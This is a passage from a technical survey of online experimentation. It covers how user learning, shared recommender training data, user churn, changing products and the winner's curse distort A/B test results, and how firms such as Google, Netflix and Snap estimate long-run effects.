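The measurements could reflect something peculiar to people who keep the same cookie for months. The researchers reply that ad quality would then not predict the effect so reliably, and that larger changes produced larger effects. This is good evidence that users learned to ignore poor ads, but weaker evidence about how much ads bother people, since Google measured clicks. In a field experiment on Facebook, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 users install a browser extension that hid 82 percent of ads for some of them. Hiding the ads raised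 time on the platform by only 6 percent. People may learn to ignore ads without spending much less time on the service.

### Estimating learning from an ordinary test

Google's design needs a large pool of users and special software. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, propose a cheaper method that Microsoft uses on ordinary A/B tests. Let T(t) and C(t) be the average outcomes in period t for the users on the new and old versions. The estimate is how much the gap between them has changed since the first period:

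learned effect = (T(t) − T(1)) − (C(t) − C(1))

One of their examples is a test on the Microsoft News homepage, which replaced a button for Outlook.com with one for the Mail app. Clicks rose by 4.7 percent on the page as a whole, 28 percent on the button and 27 percent on the button beside it. The gain shrank quickly day by day, and the method confirmed the decline (p = 0.0083). The researchers think that people kept pressing the button because they expected their usual mail page, then pressed the one beside it to see whether that had changed too. Microsoft stopped the test early to spare users further confusion.

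The method is precise because it compares the same people at different times. In a simulated 14-day test with a true learning rate of 0.33, it gave an average estimate of 0.34, with a standard error of 0.05. A version of Google's design gave 0.58, with a standard error of 2.1, because it had to divide the users into 14 groups. That version moves each new group permanently to the new page, whereas Google's own design returns users to the pool and can draw on them again, so its disadvantage is probably smaller.

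The simpler method counts any change in the gap as learning, even one caused by a shopping season. Sadeghi and colleagues consider large distortions of this kind rare, but Google's researchers found that even small ones could hide the effect they wanted to measure. Both may be right about their own cases, because the confusion over the mail button was large and faded within days, while ads blindness was slight and built up over months. The simpler method is therefore better for quickly checking for novelty effects than for measuring small, slow ones.

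### The multi-cohort method

Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, make fuller use of tests that users join on different days. Let T(k, d) be the average outcome on day d for users who joined the new version on day k. Then

T(k, k + t) − T(k + t, k + t)

compares people who have had the new version for t days with people who are just starting, on the same calendar day. In a 14-day test there are 11 such pairs for t = 3, one for each possible value of k. The method averages them, giving each a weight proportional to 1 divided by its variance, so that noisy pairs count for less.

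To estimate the whole effect of the change, not just the learned part, the researchers apply the same averaging to the gap between treatment and control users who joined on the same day. They then fit an exponential curve and take the level it approaches as the long-run effect.

They also deal with people who leave. In their example, a streaming service inserts an ad between one stream and the next. Users click on the ads at first, then learn to ignore them, and some give up on the service. An average over the remaining users misses that loss. The researchers therefore fit separate curves for the share of users who stay, and estimate the change in *remaining lifetime value*: the difference between the groups in

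Σ (clicks per active user on day t) × (share of users still active on day t)

summed over all future days. In 100 simulations of this case, the average effect in the first week was +0.32 and the estimated long-run effect per active user was close to zero, at +0.02. The estimated change in lifetime value was −0.70. A firm that relied on either of the other two figures could have launched a change that lost it money.

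In a separate comparison, also with 100 simulations, the method's confidence intervals for the learning curve were half as wide as those from Google's design. Its average error in the long-run effect was only slightly smaller, at 0.13 against 0.15, a difference that could be due to chance. The simulations were also favourable to the method. The researchers took real clicks from 41,768 users and added effects that followed exponential curves, the shape the method assumes, and they assigned joining dates at random. In a real test, people who arrive on the first day are often the heaviest users, so researchers comparing them with later arrivals could mistake a difference in people for learning. This problem affects the estimate of the whole effect less, because each day's arrivals have their own control group.

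### The case that short tests are usually enough

Firms run far more short tests than long ones, so it matters how often the short ones are wrong. Sigerson and colleagues cite two studies to support the practitioners' impression that effects rarely reverse sign. In a 2012 study, Microsoft could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other. A 2024 Google study found that short-run effects usually have at least the right sign.

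The most detailed public evidence comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examines 1,098 new variants of the company's personalization algorithms. It compares decisions based on a metric's daily average over 63 days with decisions based on a prediction of that average from the first 14 days. The decisions matched about 95 percent of the time. The predictions would not have led Netflix to launch any variant that did significant harm over the 63 days.

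The 95 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79 percent of variants had no statistically significant effect in the 63-day results. The two-week predictions identified 65 percent of the variants that were worth launching based on those results. Of the variants they identified, 79 percent were worth launching.

If the 95 percent refers to launch decisions, these figures imply that roughly 10 variants in every 100 deserved a launch. The two-week rule would have found about 6 of them, missed 3 and launched 2 others. A rule of never launching anything would have agreed with the 63-day results about 90 percent of the time. (The figure can hardly refer to a three-way split into gains, losses and unclear results. The prediction left about 86.5 percent of variants unclear, so the two methods must have disagreed on at least 7.5 percent.)

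The absence of harmful launches is more reassuring, but by the same arithmetic, following the prediction would have led to only about 85 launches. Even if those cases were independent, seeing no failures would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.5 percent. Some of the agreement also comes from overlap, because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days.

Zhang and colleagues argue that Netflix should still prefer short tests. At 65 percent recall, Netflix would need about 53 percent more experiments to find as many good variants, but shortening tests from two months to two weeks could free up much more capacity than that. The argument assumes that extra experiments cost little, that they would be as promising as the existing ones, and that gains from different launches add up. These assumptions are often reasonable for a firm with many small ideas to try.

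### Documented reversals

Several firms have nevertheless seen a change look good at first and turn out badly, or the reverse. Sigerson and colleagues list the four cases in the table. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the first two after an earlier industry workshop.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
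|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed several content-quality terms from the ranking for a random group | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered by three months and rose above that of a holdout |
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent down | Time spent up after a year |
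| Bing deliberately gave worse search results | More effort refining searches | Fewer return visits |

The largest effects in Facebook's holdout came from the terms that penalized clickbait and "ad farms", pages that exist mainly to show ads. The one-month figure comes from an internal Facebook document that later became public. For the two-year result, Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2023 book by Horwitz and give only the direction of the effect. The YouTube figures come from Cristos Goodrow of YouTube, as quoted in a 2017 book by Doerr. These are credible accounts of randomized comparisons, but outsiders can't check the sample sizes or the uncertainty.

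The Bing case is more a conflict between two metrics than a reversal in one. People searched harder to finish the same task, then gradually lost confidence in the service. A firm could mistake the extra searching for engagement.

In most of these cases users probably learned what to expect, as viewers do with misleading thumbnails. But unlike Google's experiment designs, the published results don't separate learning from other causes. YouTube's watch time might also have recovered because the recommender got better at finding other videos to recommend, or because people who made tabloid-style videos started making something else.

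### Changes in size

An effect can keep its sign over time and still change enough to alter a decision. Pinterest tested badges, the markers on an app's icon that show something new is waiting. In an experiment that lasted more than a year, the gain in daily active users fell from 7 percent to 2.5 percent. If badges had drawbacks that only a gain of at least 5 percent would justify, the early result would have led to the wrong decision.

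The effects of a change can also grow over time. The music service Pandora varied the number of audio ads over 21 months and found that effects after a year could be more than twice those after two months. A YouTube experiment that made homepage recommendations more diverse increased the number of people who watched at least one video a day, and the gain grew over more than four months.

Facebook has tested feeds that are closer to chronological order. In one experiment, time spent was down 3 percent after 10 days and still falling when the test ended. In a later experiment, it averaged 20 percent lower over three months. The two feeds may have differed in other ways, so the comparison only suggests how much of the long-run effect a ten-day test can miss.

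### Why both bodies of evidence can be right

The evidence for relying on short experiments mostly comes from different kinds of changes than the evidence against it. Netflix's 200 tests were all of personalization algorithms. According to Sigerson and colleagues, reversals are more common when a firm changes its signals of content quality or relevance, gets more money out of a game's players, or changes prices.

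Short tests of quality signals are likely to mislead because quality and immediate engagement often conflict. Participants in the earlier workshop reported negative correlations between the two, especially for political and health content. A price change can also have opposite short-run and long-run effects, even without any user learning. Airbnb has to allow for the time between a booking and the stay, because a higher price may lose an early booking for a room that someone else later takes, and a short test would count only the loss.

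Practitioners reported that changes in the ranking of social media content can affect daily active users gradually, with the effect taking around a month to reach half its eventual size (its half-life). If the effect starts from zero and approaches its eventual size exponentially, the share reached after t days is 1 − 2^(−t/30).

| Days since the change | Share of the eventual effect reached | Average share since the start |
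|---|---|---|
| 14 | 28% | 15% |
| 28 | 48% | 26% |
| 63 | 77% | 47% |
| 90 | 88% | 58% |
| 180 | 98% | 76% |

A 63-day average like Netflix's would capture less than half of an effect that grew this slowly. Similar results at two weeks and two months therefore don't rule out a surprise after a year or two, as happened at Facebook. Netflix's effects may well settle faster, since the half-life comes from social media.

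The long tests that firms run are also not a representative sample. Teams usually end an ordinary experiment early if its effect is very large in either direction, and they reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. They are especially quick to stop obviously bad changes, so firms know less about how harm develops than about how gains do. Published results are biased the other way, because a reversal is more interesting to report than a test that went as expected. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that systematic public evidence is scarce. The available evidence supports trusting the sign of a short test for a routine ranking change, but it is too limited to estimate the risk of a reversal for other kinds of change.

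All of these experiments measured outcomes that matter to the business, such as clicks, watch time, active users and revenue. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos counts as a success because watch time recovered, and it would have counted as a failure if viewers had watched less, even if they had been better off. (The section on choosing a measure covers whether retention shows benefit.) The same designs would work with other outcomes. For example, after three months of heavier advertising, Google could have shown both groups the same page and surveyed them. But according to the workshop participants, ranking changes seldom affect satisfaction or wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect.

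### Surrogates, and how they fail

Firms that can't wait for a long-run outcome use a *surrogate*, a short-run measurement that predicts it. Doctors do the same when they judge a drug by its effect on blood pressure instead of waiting to count heart attacks.

The simplest surrogate is the short-run version of the same metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. A firm might use the effect on daily active users over two weeks to predict the effect after six months. Practitioners find this method hard to improve on, and it is easy to explain to those who decide on launches. It works poorly for rare events, such as travel bookings, and for outcomes with no short-run version, such as whether someone is active at least once a month.

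In 2019, Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed a more elaborate method, the *surrogate index*. A firm finds users whose short-run and long-run behaviour it knows, and fits a model that predicts the long-run outcome from the short-run measurements. It then applies the model to the treatment and control groups in a new experiment. The difference between the two groups' average predictions is the estimated long-run effect.

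For this to give the right answer, several things have to be true:

- The short-run measurements capture every route by which the change affects the long-run outcome.
- Nothing unmeasured drives both the short-run measurements and the long-run outcome in the data used to fit the model.
- The relationship between them is the same in the new experiment as in the old data.

The requirement about routes fails if users change in ways that aren't measured. Suppose two viewers each clicked ten times today, but one of them has begun to distrust the thumbnails. An index based on clicks would predict the same future for both. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, compare the requirement to the Markov assumption in reinforcement learning, that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. In the earlier notation,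 the measurements have to stand in for all of s(t).

A permanent change breaks this requirement even if the firm measures users' states perfectly, because the new version, v′, continues to affect people after the test ends. Two people in the same state at day 14 will have different futures if one keeps the new version and the other keeps the old one.

Unmeasured causes, such as how much free time people have, are a problem. People with plenty of free time use a service heavily both this week and next year, so this week's use predicts next year's. But getting a busy person to use the service more this week may not bring them back next year. Researchers at Pandora tested many ways of estimating long-run effects from ordinary usage data against the results of the 21-month experiment. The estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign. Such estimates can also look more certain than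 they are, because a prediction varies less than the outcome and the confidence interval leaves out the risk that the assumptions are false.

Past experiments are a better basis than ordinary usage data for predicting long-run effects from short-run ones, but few firms have enough long experiments. Simply comparing results across experiments is also misleading, because chance can put more heavy users in one group. That group will then have both more clicks and better retention, so the two will seem linked even when the change did nothing. Firms can avoid this by randomly splitting the users in each experiment into two halves, then measuring the short-run effect in one half and the long-run effect in the other.

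To choose a rule for launching changes, Netflix used 123 past tests to estimate what it would have gained under different rules, as *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes. Netflix then adopted a new proxy metric, which it had computed for 257 tests by the time of the paper. The researchers chose past tests that resembled the future ones, because a proxy that works for notifications may be misleading for changes to ranking. A proxy can also be more reliable for some users than for others, so *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes a way to score an existing proxy and find the groups for whom it fails.

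A surrogate that has worked for years can stop predicting long-run outcomes once teams optimize for it. Suppose that in past experiments, people who were active on day 7 were more likely to be active on day 60, because both reflected how useful they found the product. A team that has to raise day-7 activity can send everyone a notification every seven days. More people then open the app on day 7, but the product is no more useful, so the prediction for day 60 is too high. One of the workshop's participants gave this example of "metric gaming". A firm can also cause this problem unintentionally if it tries hundreds of variants and keeps those with the highest predicted retention, because it will tend to choose ones whose retention is overestimated.

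### When to pay for a long test

A long test delays decisions and takes up users who could be in other experiments. It is most likely to repay those costs in these circumstances:

- The change affects content quality, search relevance, ad load, notifications or prices, where reversals or slow effects have occurred before.
- The daily effect is still rising or falling when the short test ends.
- The product is new or the change is radical, so no earlier long test resembles it.
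- Users make the important decision at fixed intervals. A service with monthly subscriptions needs to run the test past at least one renewal date.
- The team designed the change to raise the surrogate that will judge it.
- A plausible shift in the size of the effect would change the decision, as in the badge example.

A short test is usually enough to approve a small, easily reversed change to a ranking algorithm in a product where short and long tests have agreed before.

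The length of the test should depend on how fast users adapt. If adaptation has a half-life of one month, the effect on the last day of a three-month test is about seven-eighths of the eventual effect, so a firm should look at the last weeks of the test as well as the average. It can use the cookie-cookie-day design if it needs to track users' learning during the test, or a post-period if it can wait.

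A firm also needs some long tests to check its surrogate, and Sigerson and colleagues think even a few are valuable for this. These tests would be more informative if the firm chose some of them at random from ordinary launches. If it extends only its most important tests, it never finds out how well the surrogate works for the thousands of others.

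## Testing while the product and its models keep changing

The designs in the previous section require each group's version to stay the same until the test ends. Few products go that long without changing. Their models retrain on each day's data, people join and leave, and engineers launch other changes every week. Any of these can make an ordinary A/B test misleading, and adding up the gains from successive tests can also mislead.

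### When both versions learn from the same data

Suppose a video service tests two ranking rules that use the same model to predict how long people will watch. If users on the new rule see more long videos, the model learns more about long videos, and its predictions change for users on the old rule too. To decide whether to launch, the firm needs to know the difference between giving everyone the new rule and giving everyone the old one. But the test compares two groups that share a model trained on data from both.

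Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error *symbiosis bias* in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. In their model, a user's outcome depends on which version they have and on how much the system can learn from other users' data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feed with no recent data gets 6 clicks per user a day, and that data from a full launch of the old version add 4. The new version tries out more unfamiliar videos, which lowers clicks by 0.5, but data from its full launch would add 6. The benefit is proportional to the amount of data.

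| Who has which version | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on one version | 10 | 11.5 | +1.5 |
| Half on each, shared data | 11 | 10.5 | −0.5 |
| Half on each, separate data | 8 | 8.5 | +0.5 |

When the versions share data, both gain 2 + 3 = 5 clicks from it, but only the new version loses clicks by trying unfamiliar videos, so the test shows a loss for a change that would have been a clear gain. Brennan and colleagues show that whenever data help both versions equally, a test with shared data makes the version that produces less useful data look better than it is.

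The field evidence comes from a large recommender system that boosted recently published content in randomly chosen countries. People in countries without the boost also watched more of this content if their earlier viewing overlapped more with that of the boosted countries. This is consistent with a shared model carrying over what it had learned from the boosted countries, although countries with similar tastes might have changed together anyway. A shared model may also have raised late-night viewing in the control group of the sleep-reminder experiment in this way.

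*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) examines when the bias from sharing data is large enough to make a test pick the wrong winner. Bandit algorithms choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. A greedy algorithm always picks the option with the best average so far, so it can settle on a poor one and keep incurring losses. If it shares data with an algorithm that explores, it benefits from the other's discoveries without exploring itself. Its expected total loss then stays below a constant however long the test runs, and it appears to win. By contrast, when an algorithm is worse because it explores too much, the test still picks the right winner, at least for the standard types of algorithm covered by the proofs.

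The paper suggests a check for firms that are gradually increasing a version's share of users. If moving users to the apparent winner lowers the average across all users, the test may have picked the wrong version. In the example, the overall average is 10.75 clicks when each version has half of the users. Raising the old version's share to 90 percent lowers the average to 10.15, even though the old version still beats the new one by 0.5. The check takes little extra work, but the firm has to let the models retrain at each stage, and a seasonal dip between stages could cause a false alarm.

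Zheng and Zhao (2025) argue in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* that small test groups usually bias results towards the existing version, because it produces most of the data and creators have little reason to adapt to a version that few people see. In one of their cases, a new thumbnail format had no clear effect in tests before launch but a positive effect afterwards, possibly because creators had redesigned their thumbnails to fit it. The paper gives no figures, and a before-and-after comparison could reflect other changes. Shared data can also favour a new version, as the greedy algorithm shows.

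### Separating the data

One remedy is to train each version only on its own group's data. In the table, the estimated effect then has the right sign but is only a third of the true gain, because each model has half the data it would have after a launch.

Groups of unequal size make this much worse. If only a tenth of users had the new version, training a separate model for each group would make the new version appear to get 3.5 fewer clicks (6.1 against 9.6). Comparing it with an equally small control group that has its own model would reduce the apparent loss to 0.3 clicks, but the new version would still look worse when it is actually better.

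Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, compared several remedies in a simulation. A platform chooses among 100 videos for each user by adding the predicted viewing time to α times the predicted chance that the user will finish it. The test compares α = 9 with α = 10, which changes the share of short videos users see. Each simulated test had 1.28 million users, and Si ran each kind of test 100 times. The table gives the average error in the estimated effect on the share of short videos, in percentage points, with the standard deviation across tests in brackets. The last column shows how often tests of two identical versions found a "significant" difference in that share, which should happen 5 percent of the time.

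| Training during the test | Half of users on new version | A fifth on new version | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data | +1.8 (0.2) | +1.7 (0.2) | 4% |
| No retraining | +1.1 (0.1) | +1.3 (0.1) | 6% |
| Separate data | −0.3 (1.5) | −1.9 (2.0) | 94% |
| Weighted data | +0.2 (0.4) | +0.2 (0.4) | 45% |

When a fifth of users had the new version, separating the data caused an error about as large as sharing it did, but in the opposite direction. Freezing the models also left a large error, because the launched product would keep learning.

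The false alarms occur because everyone in a group shares one model, so a chance difference in its training affects them all. The usual formula for the standard error treats users as independent. With separate data, it gave a standard error of 0.1 points, but the results varied by 1.5. Adding users to the same two groups doesn't reduce the variation from training, because the test still compares only two trained models.

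A firm can also divide the catalogue, so that each group sees only its own share of the videos. In simulations by Brennan and colleagues with 100 users and 1,000 items, this generally reduced the bias most. But the firm is then testing the product with a smaller catalogue. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured the effect of this at Snap by giving separate groups the same recommendation policy. With the share of viewers fixed at 10 percent, cutting the share of creators from 70 to 10 percent reduced viewing time for new, unfamiliar content by 12.3 percent. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large, but tests of this kind usually concern new content.

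One might expect the loss to disappear on a large platform, where a tenth of the catalogue is still enormous. Shen and colleagues show that this depends on how rare the best matches are. If the quality of matches follows a power law with index a, keeping a share p of the catalogue reduces the expected quality of the best match by about

1 − p^(1/a)

whatever the size of the catalogue. With a = 10 and p = 0.1, the loss is 21 percent. For distributions with fewer extreme matches, the loss does shrink as the catalogue grows, though sometimes very slowly. Both groups bear this cost, so the comparison between them may still be fair, but it could undervalue a version whose strength is finding rare good videos.

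Another option is to randomize whole clusters of people with similar tastes, such as countries. Each version then learns mostly from its own users, and the firm doesn't have to discard any data. In simulations by Brennan and colleagues, clustering reduced the bias least but didn't introduce a new bias in the opposite direction. The results are also less precise, because there are fewer clusters than users.

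### Weighting and filtering shared data

Si's own remedy is to keep all the data but give each record a weight. Let p be the share of users on the new version. To train the new version's model, a record with features x gets the weight

w(x) = Pr(new version | x) / p

Suppose half of the users are on each version, and long videos make up 60 percent of viewing in the new group and 40 percent in the old. Long videos then make up half of the pooled data. A long video in the pool has a 0.6 chance of coming from the new group, so its weight for the new version's model is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a short one gets 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. After weighting, long videos make up 60 percent of the data, as they do in the new group. The two weights swap for the old version's model.

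The firm has to train another model to estimate these probabilities, but a rough one was enough in the simulation. Weighting corrects the mix of data but doesn't add any. If only the new version tries out some type of video, its model still learns about that type from just one group of users. The method also gave far too many false alarms for the share of short videos. The false alarm rates for viewing time and finishing rates were 9 and 11 percent, much closer to the intended 5 percent. Si concludes that the method needs better estimates of uncertainty.

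A newer approach throws out the most misleading records. Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, developed it for an advertising company whose system chooses an ad for each request, bids to show it, and learns only from the auctions it wins. When they train one version, they filter out records from the other version if the two models disagree too much about which ad to show or how much to bid.

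In their simulation, the researchers measured how far each model's choices were from those of a model trained without interference. The distance was 6.6 with shared data, 0.8 with separate data, and 0.5 with a filter that kept the other version's records only if both models would have chosen the same ad, which was true of 22 percent of them. In a live test, the cost per click in local currency was 19.6 for the reference model, 20.0 for a model trained with a filter on bids alone, 10.7 with separate data, and 9.7 with shared data.

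The live result is much weaker than it looks because it comes from three days of measurement with one advertiser, and the 95 percent intervals for the reference model (13.3 to 32.2) and for shared data (6.0 to 20.1) overlap. The filter that came closest in the live test had done no better than shared data in the simulation. Oh and colleagues take this mismatch to mean that each firm has to find its own best filter, but chance could also explain it.

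### Users who join and leave

A test can mislead even if each version has its own perfectly trained model, because a change in who leaves takes a long time to change who is there. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, analyses this with a model in which a fixed number of people join in every period. Each person's chance of leaving at the end of a period is

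(1 − q)(1 − e)

where q is the quality of the recommendations that the person gets, and e stands for everything else that keeps people on the service, which the system can't observe. Once the numbers joining and leaving balance, the number of users of each type is the number who join per period divided by the chance of leaving.

In Ma's illustration, the system serves one observable segment well, with q = 0.75, and another badly, with q = 0.25. When they join, half the people in each segment have e = 0.75 and half have e = 0.25. A new algorithm raises q from 0.25 to 0.44 in the badly served segment but lowers it from 0.75 to 0.70 in the other. If a million people join each period, Ma's formulas give the following results.

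| | Before | During a one-period test | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Share of users who leave per period | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| Users, in millions, if everyone gets the new algorithm | 7.11 | 7.14 (end of period) | 6.86 |

In the test, the new algorithm does better than the old one on both quality and retention. After a full launch, the number of users stays above its old level until the seventh period, then settles 3.5 percent below it.

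The badly served segment improves quickly because its members come and go often. In the other segment, the most loyal users stay an average of 16 periods under the old algorithm, so small extra losses take a long time to add up. That segment eventually shrinks from 5.33 to 4.49 million users, while the badly served one grows only from 1.78 to 2.37 million.

Ma leaves the remedy to future research, but in this model the firm can predict its long-run number of users from the test itself. During the test, 11.1 percent of the well-served segment and 21.1 percent of the other segment leave. Half a million people join each segment per period, so the long-run total is 0.5/0.111 + 0.5/0.211, or about 6.9 million users. This works because the new algorithm changes the chance of leaving by the same factor for everyone in a segment. Real users won't respond so uniformly, and a short test may see too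 few departures to estimate the rates well.

The analysis is purely theoretical, so the frequency of such reversals is unknown. In the model, a new algorithm can win on both measures and then do harm only if the proportional gain in the badly served segment is more than nine times the loss in the other. The model also assumes a mature service, a steady supply of newcomers and no other changes while the population settles.

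The new algorithm makes the service smaller and lowers average quality among its current users. But it gives a typical newcomer recommendations of quality 0.57 instead of 0.50, so someone who cares about everyone who tries the service might still prefer it.

### A holdout from a product that changes every week

Slow effects like these are a good reason to keep a holdout, but the main product will change many times before the holdout ends. Sigerson and colleagues suggest treating each user's outcome as a function of the whole sequence of versions. Let Z1 be the version that a user has in week 1, Z2 the version in week 2, and so on. The outcome in week t is then

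Y(Z1, Z2, …, Zt)

In a *cumulative holdout*, most users receive every update, v1, v2, …, vt, while the holdout stays on the original version, v0. Random assignment identifies the average of

Y(v1, v2, …, vt) − Y(v0, v0, …, v0)

Comparing users with the holdout shows how different they are in week t because the firm launched this series of changes instead of none, but not which changes were responsible. Suppose a service introduces clearer thumbnails in March and more notifications in September, and in December its users are 3 percent more active than the holdout. The thumbnails could have added 5 percent and the notifications taken away 2, or each could have done nothing without the other. Two more groups, each with only one of the changes, would distinguish between these possibilities. But twenty changes have over a million combinations, so a firm can do this only for the few changes it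 doubts most.

A cumulative holdout also doesn't identify the long-run effect of the latest version, because that would require users who had that version throughout. If the spring version led people to distrust thumbnails, their distrust may lower the December results even if the December version is harmless. Randomly assigning newcomers to the latest or the original version avoids this history, though newcomers may differ from existing users. The firm can also give the holdout group and the group that received the updates the same version w for a while, then compare Y(v1, …, vt, w) with Y(v0, …, v0, w). Any remaining difference comes from the earlier versions' effects on users, as in the post-period of Google's ad experiments.

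The firm must also decide whether and how to retrain the holdout's model. If the model is frozen, it won't be trained on new videos, and the gap between the holdout and other users will grow partly because the model is out of date. If the firm retrains it on everyone's data, it will benefit from data that the newer versions helped generate. Training it on the holdout's data alone could leave it with too little data. None of these choices recreates the product that would have existed without the changes, so a firm might run two small holdouts, one frozen and one retrained, to see how much the choice matters.

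A holdout that enrols nobody after its first week also gradually becomes a sample of loyal users. The firm has to keep randomly assigning new users to the holdout, or it will miss the changes in population that Ma describes.

### Adding up the wins

Many firms have no holdout and instead add up the gains from successive tests. (A later section describes a chatbot company, Slingshot, that does this.) The total is usually too high because firms launch the versions with the best results, and good results are partly luck. Statisticians call this overestimate the *winner's curse*.

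Suppose a firm tests three variants that do nothing, and compares each with a baseline that it knows exactly. Each measured lift is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard error of 1 percentage point. The expected lift of the best one follows in three steps:

1. The difference between two such lifts has a standard deviation of √2, so the average gap between any two is √2 × √(2/π) = 1.13 points.
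2. For any three numbers, the distance from lowest to highest is half the sum of the three gaps between pairs. On average it is therefore 1.5 × 1.13 = 1.69 points.
3. The distribution is symmetric around zero, so the highest is on average half that distance above zero, or 0.85 points.

If the firm launches the variant that measured best each time, eight rounds appear to raise the metric by 1.0085⁸ − 1, or about 7 percent, even though the true gain is zero. The error comes entirely from picking the highest measurement in each round, since each of the 24 measurements was unbiased on its own.

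Launching only statistically significant winners reduces the number of mistakes, but the winners' apparent lifts are more exaggerated. If the firm requires a lift of at least 1.96 points, about 7 percent of these tests will produce a winner, with an average apparent lift of about 2.3 points.

*Shrinkage* corrects the estimates by pulling them towards what is typical. Suppose the true effects of a firm's variants have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ, and the standard error of each measurement is σ. If both are normally distributed, the expected true effect of a variant with a measured lift x is

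x × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The firm can estimate τ from past tests, because measured lifts have a variance of τ² + σ². If σ is 1 point and past lifts have a variance of 1.25, then τ² is 0.25 and the shrinkage factor is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. A measured lift of 2 points then gives an expected true lift of 0.4 points. If three useless variants were part of a long series of useless variants, the variance would be close to 1 and their estimated lifts would shrink almost to zero.

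If the assumptions hold, choosing the best variant doesn't bias the shrunken estimate, because the formula applies to every variant with the same measured lift, whether or not the firm launches it. But if most changes do nothing and a few have large effects, a single factor will shrink those large effects too much. Testing the winner again on new users requires no assumption about how effects are distributed, but it takes more time and traffic.

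The firm can then check the total against a cumulative holdout. If the tests add up to 7 percent and the holdout shows a difference of 0 with a standard error of 1.5 points, the claimed total is almost certainly too high. The winner's curse is one possible reason, but gains may also fade, overlap or reach the holdout through a shared model. If the individual gains shrink as soon as the firm repeats the tests, luck is the most likely explanation. If they hold up separately but the total doesn't, the changes probably interfere with each other or their effects fade later.

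### Choosing a remedy

| Problem | When to suspect it | Sign in the data | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared training data | Versions differ in what they show, and their models retrain on pooled logs | The control group's feed shifts towards the new version's, or the overall average falls as the apparent winner gains users | Weight the data, or separate them with equal groups | Extra models and less certain results |
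| Changing population | A change helps one segment and slightly harms another whose members stay longer | Leaving rates move in opposite directions | Project the size of each segment from its joining and leaving rates | Large samples, because few people leave during a test |
| Changing treatment | The firm launches other updates during the test | The effect jumps when an update arrives | Hold back the doubtful changes separately, and randomize newcomers | Maintaining old versions |
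| Winner's curse | There are many variants, and their effects are small compared with the error | Gains shrink on repetition, or add up to more than the holdout shows | Shrink the estimates, or test the winner again | Delay, or reliance on past tests |

Before the main test, the firm should run several A/A tests that handle training data the same way the main test will. Too many false alarms mean the error bars are too narrow, as they were with separate training data in Si's simulation. During the test, the firm should track the control group's feed and the rate at which users leave in each segment, and keep a dated record of every other launch. Afterwards, it should shrink the winner's estimated lift before adding it to any total.

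Holdouts raise an ethical objection that short tests mostly avoid. Random assignment is easy to defend when nobody knows which version is better. But once a test has favoured the new version, a firm that keeps a holdout is deliberately leaving some people on a version it believes is worse, usually without telling them.

The objection is weaker when the belief that the new version is better rests on a two-week gain in clicks, which may be luck and may be weak evidence that anyone is better off. The people who receive the new version are then also taking a risk, and without a holdout nobody may ever learn whether it helped or harmed them. But this reply fails if the old version has a known fault, such as a security hole or a chatbot that encourages dangerous behaviour. The firm should fix such faults for everyone, even though the fix makes the comparison less clean.

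The holdout can also be smaller than the usual one percent of users. If the standard deviation of a metric is 1.5 times its mean, a holdout of 10,000 people gives a standard error of about 1.5 percent, which is enough to distinguish a gain of 7 percent from none. Detecting a gain of 1 percent with reasonable reliability would take about 180,000 people. A firm that only wants to check whether its claimed total is roughly right has little excuse for holding back hundreds of thousands of people, or for holding back the same people year after year.

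## Choosing a measure of whether users are served

A carefully designed test gives a more reliable estimate of the metric m, but it doesn't show how m relates to the user benefit b. Since no firm can log b directly, anyone judging whether users are served has to choose a stand-in for it. Each stand-in depends on an assumption that can become false as users adapt.

| Measure | Shows benefit only if | How adaptation distorts it | Main cost |
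|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | People can tell at once whether something helped | The appeal of a new style wears off, and people rate items to steer the system | Few users give ratings |
| Engagement, such as clicks or minutes | People do only what they want to do | Habits add to use | Almost none |
| Retention | People return only if a visit is worth it | Habit, dependence or a loss of alternatives brings people back | Weeks of waiting and large samples |
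| Surveys | People know how they feel and report it | Expectations change, so the same answer comes to mean something else | Few replies, and sensitivity to wording |
| Measured outcomes, such as sleep or exam results | The outcome matters to the user and the product affects it | People hand tasks over, so results improve while their own skills decline | Outside data and very large samples |
| Considered judgement months later | Distance makes people better judges | The product may have changed the values they judge by | Long delays, during which people drop out |

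### How engagement can rise while benefit falls

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy but which can observe only what they do. They compare the platform to a party host whose guest has eaten a whole bowl of crisps. The guest may want a refill, or may hope the host will take the bowl away.

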